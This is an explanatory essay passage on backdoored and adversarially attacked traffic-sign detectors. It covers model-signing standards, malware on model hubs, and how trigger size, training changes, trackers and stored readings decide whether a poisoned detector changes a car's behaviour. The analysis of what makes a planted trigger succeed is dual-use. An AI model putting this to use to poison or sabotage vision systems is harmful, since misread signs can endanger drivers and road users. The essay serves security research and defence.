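The repositories have changed a great deal since the audit, and retraining a downloaded model, as the Swedish user did, is now common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading platform for sharing them, and traced family trees of models that users had retrained from other models.

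Gu and colleagues recommended that repositories require digital signatures, and the industry has since built a standard for them. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the file format, which followed two months later. The software hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, recompute the hashes and compare them with the manifest. NVIDIA, which uses the format, points out that one signature then covers the weights and the configuration files together.

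Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign anything in the publisher's name. To reduce this risk, Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a system in which the publisher logs in and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. A log records each signature, so the publisher can watch for models that someone else has signed in its name.

Adoption varies between repositories. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, every NVIDIA model in the company's NGC catalogue has carried such a signature since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, says Google's Kaggle has also adopted it. OpenSSF has proposed that repositories automatically sign each model at upload, under the uploader's identity, and display the result.

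On Hugging Face, authors can sign their uploads with a personal key, and the platform then shows a "Verified" badge (Hugging Face, *2024 Security Feature Highlights*). Since June 2026, an author's automated build system can also publish models without a stored password or token (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026), which leaves fewer credentials to steal.

Hugging Face also scans what people upload. According to its *Malware Scanning*, a scanner examines every file each time the author changes the repository. A second scan covers pickle files, which commonly store weights and can run code when a user opens them. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the outside company has scanned four million models on the platform since October 2024.

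Attackers still get malware onto Hugging Face. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes a repository that researchers found on 7 May 2026 imitating a genuine OpenAI release. It had more than 200,000 downloads and was among the most popular on the site. Its description copied OpenAI's almost exactly, and it included a program that fetched software for stealing data from Windows computers. Hugging Face has since disabled access to it (The Hacker News, 2026). In two smaller cases, models gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded them. *Hugging Face* (heise online) covers one, which researchers named nullifAI, and *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198) documents the other, which stayed online for at least three days in March 2026.

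All three carried hostile code, which is what these scanners look for. A backdoored sign detector needs no such code. It is a file of numbers in the expected format, so an antivirus program has nothing to recognise. This may also partly explain why the known cases involve malware. A program that steals passwords leaves traces on the victim's computer, while a backdoor in the weights leaves none until someone shows the network the trigger. The lack of known cases of backdoored weights is therefore weak evidence that nobody has uploaded any.

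### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed these files and that nobody has altered them since. Signatures would have closed most of the gaps in the 2019 audit if users had checked them. An attacker who broke into the server and replaced an honest author's network could not sign the new weights with that author's key.

The check compares hashes and never runs the network on an image. If the publisher is the attacker, he trains the weights $\Theta^{adv}$, signs them and uploads them, and the user's check succeeds because she has received exactly the weights he signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the purpose of signing as confirming that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". Signing therefore doesn't protect the user from a dishonest creator, whether he published the model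 or she hired him to train it.

Those who promote signing mostly acknowledge this. Google (2025) promises that users can trust a signed model only "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that a signed upload guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. CoSAI says signing doesn't in itself guarantee a model's performance or robustness, and that the user must first decide whose signatures to accept. In the privacy-filter case, the impostors could have signed their repository under their own name and passed the check. Only a user who insisted on OpenAI's signature would have noticed that it was missing.

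Besides a list of files, publishers can sign claims about a model's test scores, or about the data and process that produced it, as CoSAI's paper describes. A signed score wouldn't help here, since the trainer of the yellow-square network could truthfully claim that it reads 89.3 percent of clean signs correctly. Claims about the training data are more promising, and Meiklejohn (2025), in *Position*, proposes using Sigstore to let publishers prove properties of their datasets. If someone other than the trainer could vouch that training used only the user's own images and labels, poisoning would be much harder to hide. The claim would have to cover the whole training process, though, because a dishonest trainer can also write weights by hand. If only the trainer vouches for the claim, it is still just his word. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is that users can trust its signer less afterwards,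 which would do little for a carmaker whose vehicles already contain the network. The signature would at least help show who supplied the network if the question of liability arose.

When the Swedish user replaces the last three layers, the files change and the original signature no longer matches them. She signs the new network herself, in good faith. A carmaker that buys it and checks her signature learns who retrained the network, but not who trained the convolutional layers that contain the trigger neurons. For this reason, CoSAI recommends chained signatures, which link each model to the ones it came from, and OpenSSF wants developers to check signatures whenever they use one model as the starting point for another. A chain wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, but once somebody found it, everyone who had built on the same upload could learn that their own network was affected.

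## Printed triggers seen from a moving camera

The stickers in the American and Swedish tests were digital. Gu and colleagues' only evidence from a real object is their photograph of a Post-it note on a stop sign. In images from a moving car's camera, such a note would at first cover only a pixel or two, then more as the car approached.

### How many pixels a note covers

An object of width $W$ at distance $d$ has an apparent width in the image of

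$$s = \frac{f\,W}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. Take $f = 1000$, which gives a field of view of about 65 degrees if the frame is 1,280 pixels wide. A common American stop sign is 762 mm across and a Post-it note 76 mm.

| Distance | Stop sign, pixels across | Note, pixels across |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| 30 m | 25.4 | 2.5 |
| 20 m | 38.1 | 3.8 |
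| 10 m | 76.2 | 7.6 |
| 5 m | 152.4 | 15.2 |

At 30 m, one to four pixels lie wholly inside the note, depending on how the note lines up with the pixel grid. In the pixels around them, the note's colour mixes with the red of the sign. A camera with twice the focal length would get the same picture from twice as far away.

Because the sign is ten times as wide as the note, it becomes readable much earlier. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) report that the smallest sign their classifier could read was 18 by 18 pixels. In the example above, a stop sign reaches that size at 42 m, where the note is 1.8 pixels wide. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) discarded pasted triggers smaller than four pixels, a size the note reaches at 19 m. A car at 50 km/h covers the 23 m between those points in about 1.7 seconds.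 If both limits applied to one backdoored detector, it would probably read the sign correctly over that stretch and then change its output. But the four-pixel limit was a rule of the experiment, not a measured threshold, and a network may well respond to a smaller patch of unusual colour.

Viewing angle matters less than distance. A note seen from an angle $\theta$ narrows by a factor of $\cos\theta$, so at 35 degrees, the largest angle Zimmer and colleagues allowed for, a width of 7.6 pixels shrinks to 6.2.

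Motion blur matters mainly at close range. A sign that stands a distance $X$ to the side of the camera's path appears $fX/d$ pixels from the centre of the image. If the car drives at speed $v$, the sign's image slides outward at

$$\frac{f\,X\,v}{d^2}$$

pixels per second. For a sign 2 m to the side, 10 m ahead of a car at 80 km/h, that comes to about 440 pixels per second. During an exposure of a hundredth of a second the sign moves 4.4 pixels, more than half the width of the note. At 30 m it moves only half a pixel. In bright sun cameras use much shorter exposures, so this is mostly a problem at dusk.

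Light also changes the note's colour, and video compression commonly stores colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction. A note 2.5 pixels wide may then have little more than one colour sample across its width. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports that distance, illumination and rain all weaken backdoors in object detectors. The researchers found that attacks had low success in the real world mainly because a trigger's apparent size changes with distance.

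### Signs filmed from a moving car

The most relevant footage comes from Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. They drove past road signs at 30 to 80 km/h with a phone on the dashboard, filming from 10 to 60 m away. The triggers on the signs were a Post-it note and a flower sticker, similar to those used in 2017. They report that the full collection, which also includes drone videos of cars, has 44 videos and more than 32,000 frames.

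The phone recorded frames 3,840 pixels wide. With an ordinary lens, its focal length would be around 2,700 pixels, and a note at 30 m would span nearly 7 pixels instead of 2.5. However, detectors often shrink frames before processing them, and shrinking these to a third of their width would remove the advantage.

Doan and colleagues conclude that the usual method, in which the attacker pastes triggers into training images, does not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world. It does work on classifiers, which are given a picture of a single object and don't have to find it in a scene. The researchers report much better results with their own method, MORPHING. In clips they have published, the detector classifies give-way signs and 80 km/h signs with a trigger as 110 km/h signs. In others, on the page *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, it misses stop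 signs with a trigger.

Dunnett and colleagues tested ordinary poisoning on the same footage and found that it works on the road, which suggests that the 2017 attack is more than a laboratory result. They trained four detectors on a large public collection of road-sign photographs with blue squares pasted onto some of the signs, then ran the detectors on the videos of signs with real blue notes. After ordinary poisoning, the detectors gave the attacker's label to between 80 and 94 percent of the marked signs. With MORPHING, they gave it to only 42 to 77 percent.

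The two teams' conclusions are hard to reconcile. They used the same footage, so the difference probably lies in which training photographs they used, how many of those carried a trigger and which detectors they chose. Dunnett and colleagues also sorted signs into broad groups instead of individual types, so their results cover signs mistaken for a different group, not a stop sign mistaken for a particular speed limit. Still, their figures are good evidence that a detector trained on photographs with pasted squares can respond to paper squares filmed from a moving car.

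Doan and colleagues' pessimism better fits attacks meant to make the detector miss the sign. On the same videos, ordinary poisoning made Faster R-CNN miss only about 0.5 percent of marked signs. It made DINO, a newer detector, miss 70 percent, so the success of even this kind of attack depends heavily on the architecture, which the user chooses.

### One sign with two labels

The 94 percent overstates the attack's effect because the usual attack success rate counts an attack as successful even when the detector also reports the true label. Detectors usually remove duplicate boxes only when their labels match, so a marked stop sign may be detected as both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also measured how often the true label remained.

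Their two figures set limits on what an attacker really wants, the share of signs that received only the false label. Let $A$ be the share with the false label, $T$ the share that kept the true one, and $R$ the share with the false label alone. Signs with both labels can't outnumber those that kept the true one, so

$$A - T \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min(A,\, 1 - T),$$

with zero as the lower limit when $A - T$ is negative. The table applies this to the filmed signs, in percent. "Altered training" is Dunnett and colleagues' own attack, which changes the loss function as well as the data.

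| Detector | Poisoning: false label | Poisoning: true label kept | Poisoning: false label alone | Altered training: false label | Altered training: true label kept | Altered training: false label alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 94 | 99 | 0–1 | 90 | 27 | 63–73 |
| FCOS | 80 | 81 | 0–19 | 85 | 44 | 41–56 |
| DINO | 80 | 22 | 58–78 | 82 | 19 | 63–81 |
| YOLOv5 | 82 | 22 | 60–78 | 68 | 31 | 37–68 |

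For Faster R-CNN, the detector in the 2017 experiment, ordinary poisoning almost always added a false label without removing the true one. A car using this detector would get two conflicting readings of nearly every marked sign, and its response would depend on the detector's confidence in each and on the car's rules for handling conflicts.

Altering the training changes this completely. A dishonest trainer can do that, unlike an attacker who only slips bad images into a public dataset, so the trainer is a greater threat than the results for ordinary poisoning suggest, at least with Faster R-CNN and FCOS. With YOLOv5, ordinary poisoning did better.

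The same study gives the most direct comparison between pasted and paper triggers. With altered training, the detectors gave the false label to 92 to 98 percent of signs with pasted squares but to only 68 to 90 percent of those with real notes. Between 2 and 8 percent of signs with pasted squares kept the true label, compared with 19 to 44 percent of those with real notes. Tests with pasted stickers evidently overstate how well a backdoor works on the road. Some of the gap may be due to the photographs rather than the paper, because the pasted test used photographs from other streets and other cameras.

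Dunnett and colleagues' main results also don't include how often a detector without the backdoor gives the attacker's label to the same marked signs, a control that mattered in 2017. The percentages are less certain than the number of frames suggests, because the thousands of frames come from a few dozen drives and show the same signs repeatedly.

### Photographs from five metres

In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report higher success rates under easier conditions. They marked 60 cm wide signs with fluorescent ink and took 104 photographs from 5 m away. They tested two detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. The attacks aimed to hide a sign, invent one or change its meaning, and each succeeded on at least 94 percent of the photographs for every model. Faster R-CNN misread all 104 when the aim was to change the sign's meaning.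 In these tests, the attack made models read other signs as stop signs, the reverse of the 2017 attack.

Success on all 104 photographs puts the failure rate below about 3 percent, but only at the one distance tested and in light roughly like that of a heavily overcast day. When Yuan and colleagues moved the camera farther back, success fell sharply beyond 20 m because the sign became too small in the image for the models to read accurately. They also found that compressing images taken at 5 m made almost no difference, but the sign is large at that distance, so the result doesn't show how compression affects a mark only two or three pixels wide.

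Yuan and colleagues argue that the loss beyond 20 m hardly reduces the danger, because a vehicle acts on a sign only once it is close enough to recognise it. This is less convincing for stop signs. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 32 m to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, so its software should have recognised the stop sign before the car reaches the range where such a trigger works well. If the camera is sharp enough to read the sign at 40 m but not the mark on it, the car may already be braking when the false reading arrives. A trigger that works only at close range would be more dangerous at low speed, or with software that drops an earlier reading as soon as a new one contradicts it.

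Physical triggers have also worked in tests without road signs. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) describes about 11,800 images in which an ordinary T-shirt or hat serves as the trigger and makes the detector miss a person. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) covers face recognition and leaves object detectors to future work. Yuan and colleagues also list a 2022 attack on lane detection that used traffic cones. These cases show that backdoors can respond to real objects, but they provide little evidence about small stickers. By the formula above, a T-shirt 50 cm wide spans 50 pixels at 10 m, more than six times the width of the note.

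### Stickers that fool honest models

Adversarial attacks on models without a backdoor are also limited by distance, angle and light. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Outline of Deception* that a physical attack needs much larger changes to the image than a digital one, because the pattern has to survive the camera, the lighting and the distortion of its shape. Their patches fooled sign classifiers without a backdoor up to 90 percent of the time, and they report that printed copies kept working from different distances and angles.

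At first, detectors were harder to fool than classifiers. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes printed stickers and posters that made sign classifiers fail in drive-by tests in 2017. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the same patterns did not fool Faster R-CNN or an early version of YOLO. That same year, a plain Post-it note made a backdoored Faster R-CNN misread a sign, while versions without a backdoor resisted stickers designed to cause errors.

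Such attacks have improved since then, but the attacker still depends on which signs a model without a backdoor confuses. Zimmer and colleagues projected patterns of near-infrared light onto signs, which people can't see but many cameras can. They found each pattern by querying a classifier repeatedly and keeping the changes that moved its output toward the label they wanted. In digital tests on German signs, they could get a speed limit sign classified as the highest limit in the set in 99.9 percent of attempts, but their best result for turning a stop sign into a speed limit sign was 76.4 percent. On American signs, the figures were 100 and 98.5 percent. They attribute the lower success with stop signs to how little they resemble speed limit signs.

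The dishonest trainer has little or none of this problem, because he can train the network to misread one sign as another however different they look. The 2017 networks misread more than 90 percent of digitally marked stop signs this way.

On the road, however, the backdoor does not clearly work better. Zimmer and colleagues drove toward their signs from 30 m away, and the classifier mistook the stop sign for a speed limit sign in 96.3 percent of frames at 10 km/h and 84.5 percent at 30 km/h, the fastest they drove for safety reasons. Those results are as good as many of Dunnett and colleagues' figures for backdoors. But the tests differ too much to rank the attacks, because Zimmer and colleagues cut the sign out of each frame first, so their classifier never had to find it, and their car drove more slowly than the one in Doan and colleagues' videos.

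*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on models without backdoors, using pictures that a detector mistakes for signs. The pictures succeeded in 83.3 percent of physical tests on average, across different distances, angles and lighting, and in 97 percent of tests on two commercial systems. An attacker who only wants to make a car brake unnecessarily may therefore not need a backdoor.

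This also makes a backdoor harder to prove after an accident. If a car misreads a sign with a sticker on it, investigators could show the same image to other honestly trained models. If the sticker fooled only the delivered network, that would suggest a backdoor but not prove it, because adversarial patterns don't always fool other models either. When Zimmer and colleagues tested patterns made for one classifier on others with a different architecture, roughly a third of the patterns failed.

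## What a misread sign does to a vehicle

A wrong label does harm only when a driver or some part of the car acts on it. The amount of harm depends on which sign the network misreads, which function uses the label, and how far the car is from the sign when the label arrives.

The 2017 attack made the detector classify a stop sign as a speed limit, so the car misses the instruction to stop and receives a false speed limit instead. A dishonest trainer could also make a car confuse one speed limit with another, such as a 30 with an 80. The 2017 detector put every speed limit into one class, but a working car has to tell them apart.

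### From the label to the road

| | Stop sign read as a speed limit | Limit read too high | Limit read too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display only | Stop symbol missing, false limit shown | Wrong number shown | Wrong number shown |
| Speed assistance with a driver | The same, and warnings follow the false limit | No warning when the driver speeds; cruise control may accelerate | Needless warnings, or the car slows |
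| Driverless system | Car may enter the junction without stopping | Car drives too fast | Car slows without reason in traffic |

When a car only displays the signs it recognizes, the driver stays in control and can see the signs too. In their tests of commercial cars, Wang, Xie and colleagues noticed that a new speed limit appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign, which is where the limit begins to apply. A stop symbol has to appear earlier, and one car displayed it until after passing the sign. A misreading matters mainly if the driver missed the sign and was relying on the display.

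Nobody in a driverless car checks how the system reads signs. If the system misses a stop sign, the car may cross a junction at full speed. A misread speed limit causes harm more gradually. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so with the same gentle braking, a car that reads a 50 km/h limit as 70 and drives at that speed needs 63 m to stop instead of 32 m.

A limit that is too low can also cause a crash. Ma and colleagues give the example of a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway, which could make a car slow so suddenly that the one behind hits it. They also made pictures that detectors mistake for signs. In a driving simulator, these pictures caused needless emergency stops in every run, while the older attacks they were compared with caused none.

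### Speed assistance in new European cars

Cars with speed assistance lie between these two cases, and the EU has made the function compulsory. The requirement was to cover new models from July 2022 and every new vehicle sold in the EU in 2024, according to ITS International. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to show the driver the limit it has determined, at least when she exceeds it, and then either to warn her or to hold the car back.

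The warning can be a flashing symbol followed by a sound or a vibrating pedal, or an accelerator that pushes back. A system that controls speed cuts engine power, and in cars and vans it may also brake at up to 3 m/s². The driver can override it by pressing harder on the accelerator, or switch it off until the next time she starts the car. The European Commission says that the driver always stays in full control of the speed.

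Suppose the real limit is 50 km/h and the car reads the sign as 30. A driver doing 50 would get a warning after about three seconds, or the car would slow to between 25 and 30 km/h unless she overrode it. If the car reads the sign as 70, she can drive at 65 without any warning. The required system never speeds the car up, so this second error leaves her roughly as protected as she would be in an older car without it. The error is more serious if cruise control adopts the false limit as its target.

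The rules cover speed limits and don't require a car to recognise stop signs. But if the network misreads a stop sign as "80", the system could still treat it as a speed limit.

The regulation allows effective methods other than a camera, including information that vehicles share in real time, and describes the combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art. A map alone would have trouble passing, because in one approval test the signs' positions must be missing from the car's map at the start. This checks that the system recognises temporary signs, such as those at roadworks.

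Maps are most useful where there is no sign to read. Highways News' *HERE launches Intelligent Speed Assistance map for carmakers* reports a map vendor's claim that camera-only systems struggle with default national limits that are not posted on signs. The European Commission says a simple map of urban area boundaries and the main motorways could be enough.

When the camera and the map disagree about a speed limit, the regulation's preamble gives the sign precedence over any other information in the vehicle. This is sensible at roadworks, where the map is likely to be out of date, but a vehicle designed on this principle can't use its map to correct a misread speed-limit sign.

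The main road test wouldn't expose a hidden trigger. The car drives up to 400 km and must determine the correct limit over at least 90 percent of the distance, and at least 80 percent on each type of road. Only undamaged, uncovered signs count, so a network that fails only on marked signs can pass, as it can in the buyer's accuracy test. The preamble states that vandals may manipulate signs, and it leaves responsibility with the driver.

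### Thirty-two metres

A gentle stop from 50 km/h takes about 32 m, as the previous section noted. The figure follows from the speed $v$, here 13.9 m/s, and the deceleration $a$, here 3 m/s²:

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 32 \text{ m}$$

The software must have classified the sign as "stop" by the time the car is that far away. A later correct reading can still help, since the car can stop in only 16 m by braking at 6 m/s², but the harder braking is more of a shock to the passengers and the driver behind.

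Cars usually combine several frames before they act. Take the 90.3 percent success rate of the yellow square as the chance that any one frame gives the false label. For illustration, assume that frames are independent, so that the result in one has no bearing on the next. If the software takes five frames and accepts the label that appears in at least three, the chance of a false result is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.903^k\, 0.097^{5-k} \approx 0.992.$$

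Voting removes occasional errors. Here the correct reading is the occasional one, so the vote makes things worse, from 90 percent wrong to 99.

Another rule is to keep any single "stop" reading, whatever the other frames say. Over ten frames, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.903^{10} \approx 0.64.$$

This assumes that the network reads "stop" whenever it doesn't read "speed limit". If it missed the sign or gave it some other label in half of the remaining 9.7 percent of cases, the chance would fall to 39 percent.

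The second rule also has drawbacks. If a detector with no backdoor wrongly reports a stop sign in 1% of frames, a system that keeps every such report would brake unnecessarily in almost 10% of ten-frame stretches. Reading ten frames also takes time. At 5 frames per second, the slower speed that Ren and colleagues measured for Faster R-CNN, the car covers 25 m between the first frame and the tenth. It would have to start reading the sign 57 m away to finish before the braking point, and at that distance the sign is only about 13 pixels wide in the camera example from the previous section. At 20 frames per second, the car covers only 6 m over the same ten frames.

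Real frames are not independent, because distance, angle and light change gradually. At 20 frames per second, the car moves only 70 cm between frames.

The recovery rate could be lower or higher than 64 percent. Suppose the trigger works in every frame on nine approaches out of ten, and in no frame on the tenth because of the sun's position. The system then recovers on only about a tenth of approaches. Suppose instead that the trigger always fails in the first of the ten frames, when the note is still too small, and works in the other nine. The average per frame is about the same, but the system always recovers because every approach includes a correct reading. A majority vote does badly in both cases. The note's small size is some reason to expect the second pattern, at least in part.

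How often an attack hides a sign can change greatly as a car approaches. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop signs with patterns meant to hide them from detectors. One pattern made YOLOv5 miss the sign in 41 percent of frames on average, but it never worked between 5 and 15 m. It worked about half the time between 25 and 30 m, and in 96 percent of frames between 30 and 35 m.

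### Stop signs in a simulator

Wang, Luo and colleagues used these measurements to test whether a hidden sign would make a car break the law. Like the other vehicle tests in this section, theirs attacked models trained without a backdoor, so the results are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

They filmed the signs from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often each detector missed them in each distance range. Then they ran a simulated car toward a virtual stop sign and dropped detections at the measured rates. The car ran the software that normally follows a detector: a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system, and a control program. They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

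The car stopped properly every time, although the most successful attack hid the sign in 71.2 percent of frames. That figure overstates the attack's effect, because the YOLOv2 detector missed even unaltered signs beyond 20 m, and every frame from farther away counted as a success for the attack.

The rest of the explanation is the tracker, which starts following an object after a few consecutive frames of detection and drops it only after a longer run of misses. The attacks mostly failed at distances where the car still had room to brake, so the tracker picked up the sign before the car was too close to stop.

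The same logic would apply to a trigger that starts working after the car has read the sign correctly. If the tracker drops a sign after six consecutive frames without the right label, a trigger that succeeds 90.3 percent of the time would cause all six misses in a given set of six frames about 54 percent of the time, again assuming independence. One setting that Wang, Luo and colleagues tried required 40 consecutive misses, which lowers the chance to 1.7 percent. A trigger that works from the first detection doesn't need a run of misses, because the tracker has no correct label to preserve.

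When the researchers redesigned the patterns to work between the braking point and the farthest distance at which the detector sees the sign, violations rose by around 70 percentage points on average, so the earlier zero did not prove the car was safe. For YOLOv5 at 35 mph, violations went from zero to ten in ten runs. At 25 mph, the car still ran the sign only once in ten runs, even after a further improvement, because it could brake later and the pattern was weak at close range.

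The success rate just before the braking point is therefore a better measure of a backdoor's danger than the average over all images, which is the only figure the 2017 study reports. A weakness of the simulation is that it dropped detections at random within each range, usually 5 m long, and so treated neighbouring frames as independent. It also tested hidden signs, whereas the backdoor replaces one sign with another.

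### What commercial cars stored

In the later study, Wang, Xie and colleagues drove four recent-model cars at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 m from a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. They tried each combination of sign, sticker and car three times. Only two combinations worked, each on all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car.

The researchers then tested how long the cars stored a reading. With the car parked, they displayed a sign for one to three seconds, then hid it for up to a minute before driving past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there on every run, whatever the waiting time. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for three seconds at most.

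This design helps against attacks that hide signs. If a car gets $m$ separate chances to store a sign, and an attack hides it on each chance with probability $x$, the sign stays hidden throughout with probability $x^m$. An attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once, so with the same probability $x$ on each chance, it succeeds with probability $1-(1-x)^m$. For $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the hiding attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time and the false-sign attack about 97 percent.

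The number of chances depends on speed. If the car detects signs from a distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to store one, then

$$m = \frac{d}{v\,t}.$$

With $d = 50$ m and $t = 1$ s, a car has 22 chances to detect the sign at 5 mph but fewer than 4 at 50 km/h. Hiding a sign was therefore harder in the slow rooftop tests than it would be on a road.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that stored readings may be a major reason why so few attacks worked. Their results fit this only loosely, because the one car that didn't store signs resisted every attack and the one car that was fooled did store them. Differences between the cars' detectors and the ones used to design the stickers probably explain much of the failure. The evidence on storage is also thin for stop signs, since only two of the cars read them and only one of those two stored the reading.

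When the researchers recalculated earlier results to allow for storage, the success rates of two of the three hiding attacks they examined fell from around 50 percent to 5 or 7 percent, even when the attacker knew the detector. The third attack's rate fell from 87 to 45 percent. The formula assumes that the chances are independent, so these figures are also estimates.

A backdoor that turns "stop" into "speed limit" is both kinds of attack. It must succeed on every chance to keep the stop sign hidden, but one success is enough to make the car store a false limit. With $x = 0.903$ and five independent chances, the car would practically always store the false limit and would miss the stop sign on 60 percent of approaches. On the other 40 percent, it would hold two contradictory readings of the same sign, if every reading the backdoor failed to change was correct.

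The car's behaviour would then depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. Wang, Xie and colleagues raise this question but leave it for future work. If the car keeps the first reading, a note that works only at close range does little harm. If it uses the latest reading, it has the false label just as it reaches the sign. For stop signs, the researchers suggest that the driver might see both symbols, together or in turn.

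The findings about the software after the detector also apply to a backdoored detector, because a tracker or a stored reading works the same way whatever caused the label. The low success rates don't apply, because the dishonest trainer made the car's detector himself. However, he may know nothing about the tracker that receives its output, and none of these studies put a backdoored detector into a complete vehicle.

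### Two inches of tape on a Tesla

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a misread sign that changed a real car's speed. Researchers at the security company made stickers that fooled their own sign classifier, then tried them on two 2016 Teslas with camera systems from the supplier Mobileye. The stickers worked almost at once. The researchers removed them one by one until only a strip of black tape about two inches long was left. The tape extended the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and the car displayed 85.

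These Teslas could set their cruise control to the speed limit they had read. When the driver switched it on by tapping a lever twice, the car began to accelerate toward 85 mph. The testers braked well before it reached that speed. The trick seemed to work only the first time the driver turned on cruise control this way.

McAfee looked at stop signs first but switched to speed-limit signs because, it said, cars at the time didn't use stop signs to control the brakes. That is no longer safe to assume, since Wang, Xie and colleagues cite Tesla as an example of a system that tries to react automatically to the signs it reads.

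*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial sign reader in real driving conditions. McAfee then showed that such an error could make a car accelerate. In what it calls very limited testing, McAfee also tried a 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera, which read the taped sign correctly.

The tape exploited a weakness in the Tesla's network that nobody had planted. But the cruise control would respond the same way to a misreading caused by a backdoor, because it received only a number. A dishonest trainer could choose a less conspicuous mark than a stretched 3 and a more believable number than 85.

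People are more likely to notice a misread speed limit if it is absurd for the road. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* points out that nearly any driver who saw an 85 mph sign on a busy city street would suspect a mistake. Software could make the same check by comparing a new limit with the type of road. It would reject 85 mph in a town but would probably accept 45 mph in place of 35.

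### What maps, other sensors and drivers can catch

Mobileye responded to McAfee that autonomous vehicles will not rely on sensors alone, and that crowdsourced maps and other data will back up the camera (News Sniffer, *Hackers trick Tesla into breaking speed limit by 50mph*). Fortune (2020) reported that cars then on sale still needed an attentive driver. A McAfee researcher told Fortune that an attack was "quite improbable" before cars became truly autonomous.

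The argument is strong for a stop sign that has stood at a junction for years. If the car's map records the sign, the map will conflict with a camera reading of a speed limit there. Other sensors may detect crossing traffic even if the camera misreads the sign, and a driver can recognise a stop sign with a yellow note on it. A crash would require all of these safeguards to fail while another road user is in the way, so a single marked stop sign is unlikely to cause one in a car with an attentive driver.

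But each safeguard has gaps. A map doesn't help with a temporary or newly installed sign. Maps also go out of date, and EU rules require reliable speed assistance for 14 years after a car is built but free map updates for only seven. The European Commission's principle is that posted numbers take precedence, so a car might follow a stop sign misread as "80" even when its map could have corrected the error.

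A crowdsourced map may not be an independent check either. If it is built from camera reports by cars with the same backdoored network, those cars could all report the same false limit, and the map would contain the same error. This depends on how the mapmaker combines reports, and a marked sign would have to stay up long enough for many cars to pass it.

It isn't clear how many cars use maps for this purpose. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that the websites and manuals for 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition in the United States mention no source other than the camera. This is weak evidence because manuals leave out a great deal, but carmakers that rely on the redundancy argument should be able to say what their cars do.

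A car can detect cross traffic only when that traffic is in view, and road authorities often put stop signs at junctions where drivers can't see far along the other road. At 50 km/h, even a car braking at 6 m/s² can't stop in time for something that appears less than 16 m ahead. Detecting cross traffic also doesn't correct a false speed limit, because the sensors may detect nothing unusual when the car drives at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone until someone steps into the road.

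The driver is the most flexible safeguard, but when the car reads a speed limit as higher than it is, the only symptom is a missing warning, so nothing alerts her to the error. A driver who has learned to rely on such warnings may also be slower to check the sign herself. A driverless car has no driver to catch the error. The EU rules allow a car to deactivate speed assistance while an automated system controls the speed, so that system needs its own check.

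Redundancy therefore offers the least protection against misread speed limits and in driverless cars. In those cases, it would help if the car at least slowed down when its sign reading conflicted with the map or with a second sign reader from a different supplier. Following the lower of two limits would be a simple way to guard against false high readings, but an attacker could then slow traffic with false low ones.

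### Signs that a model reads as text

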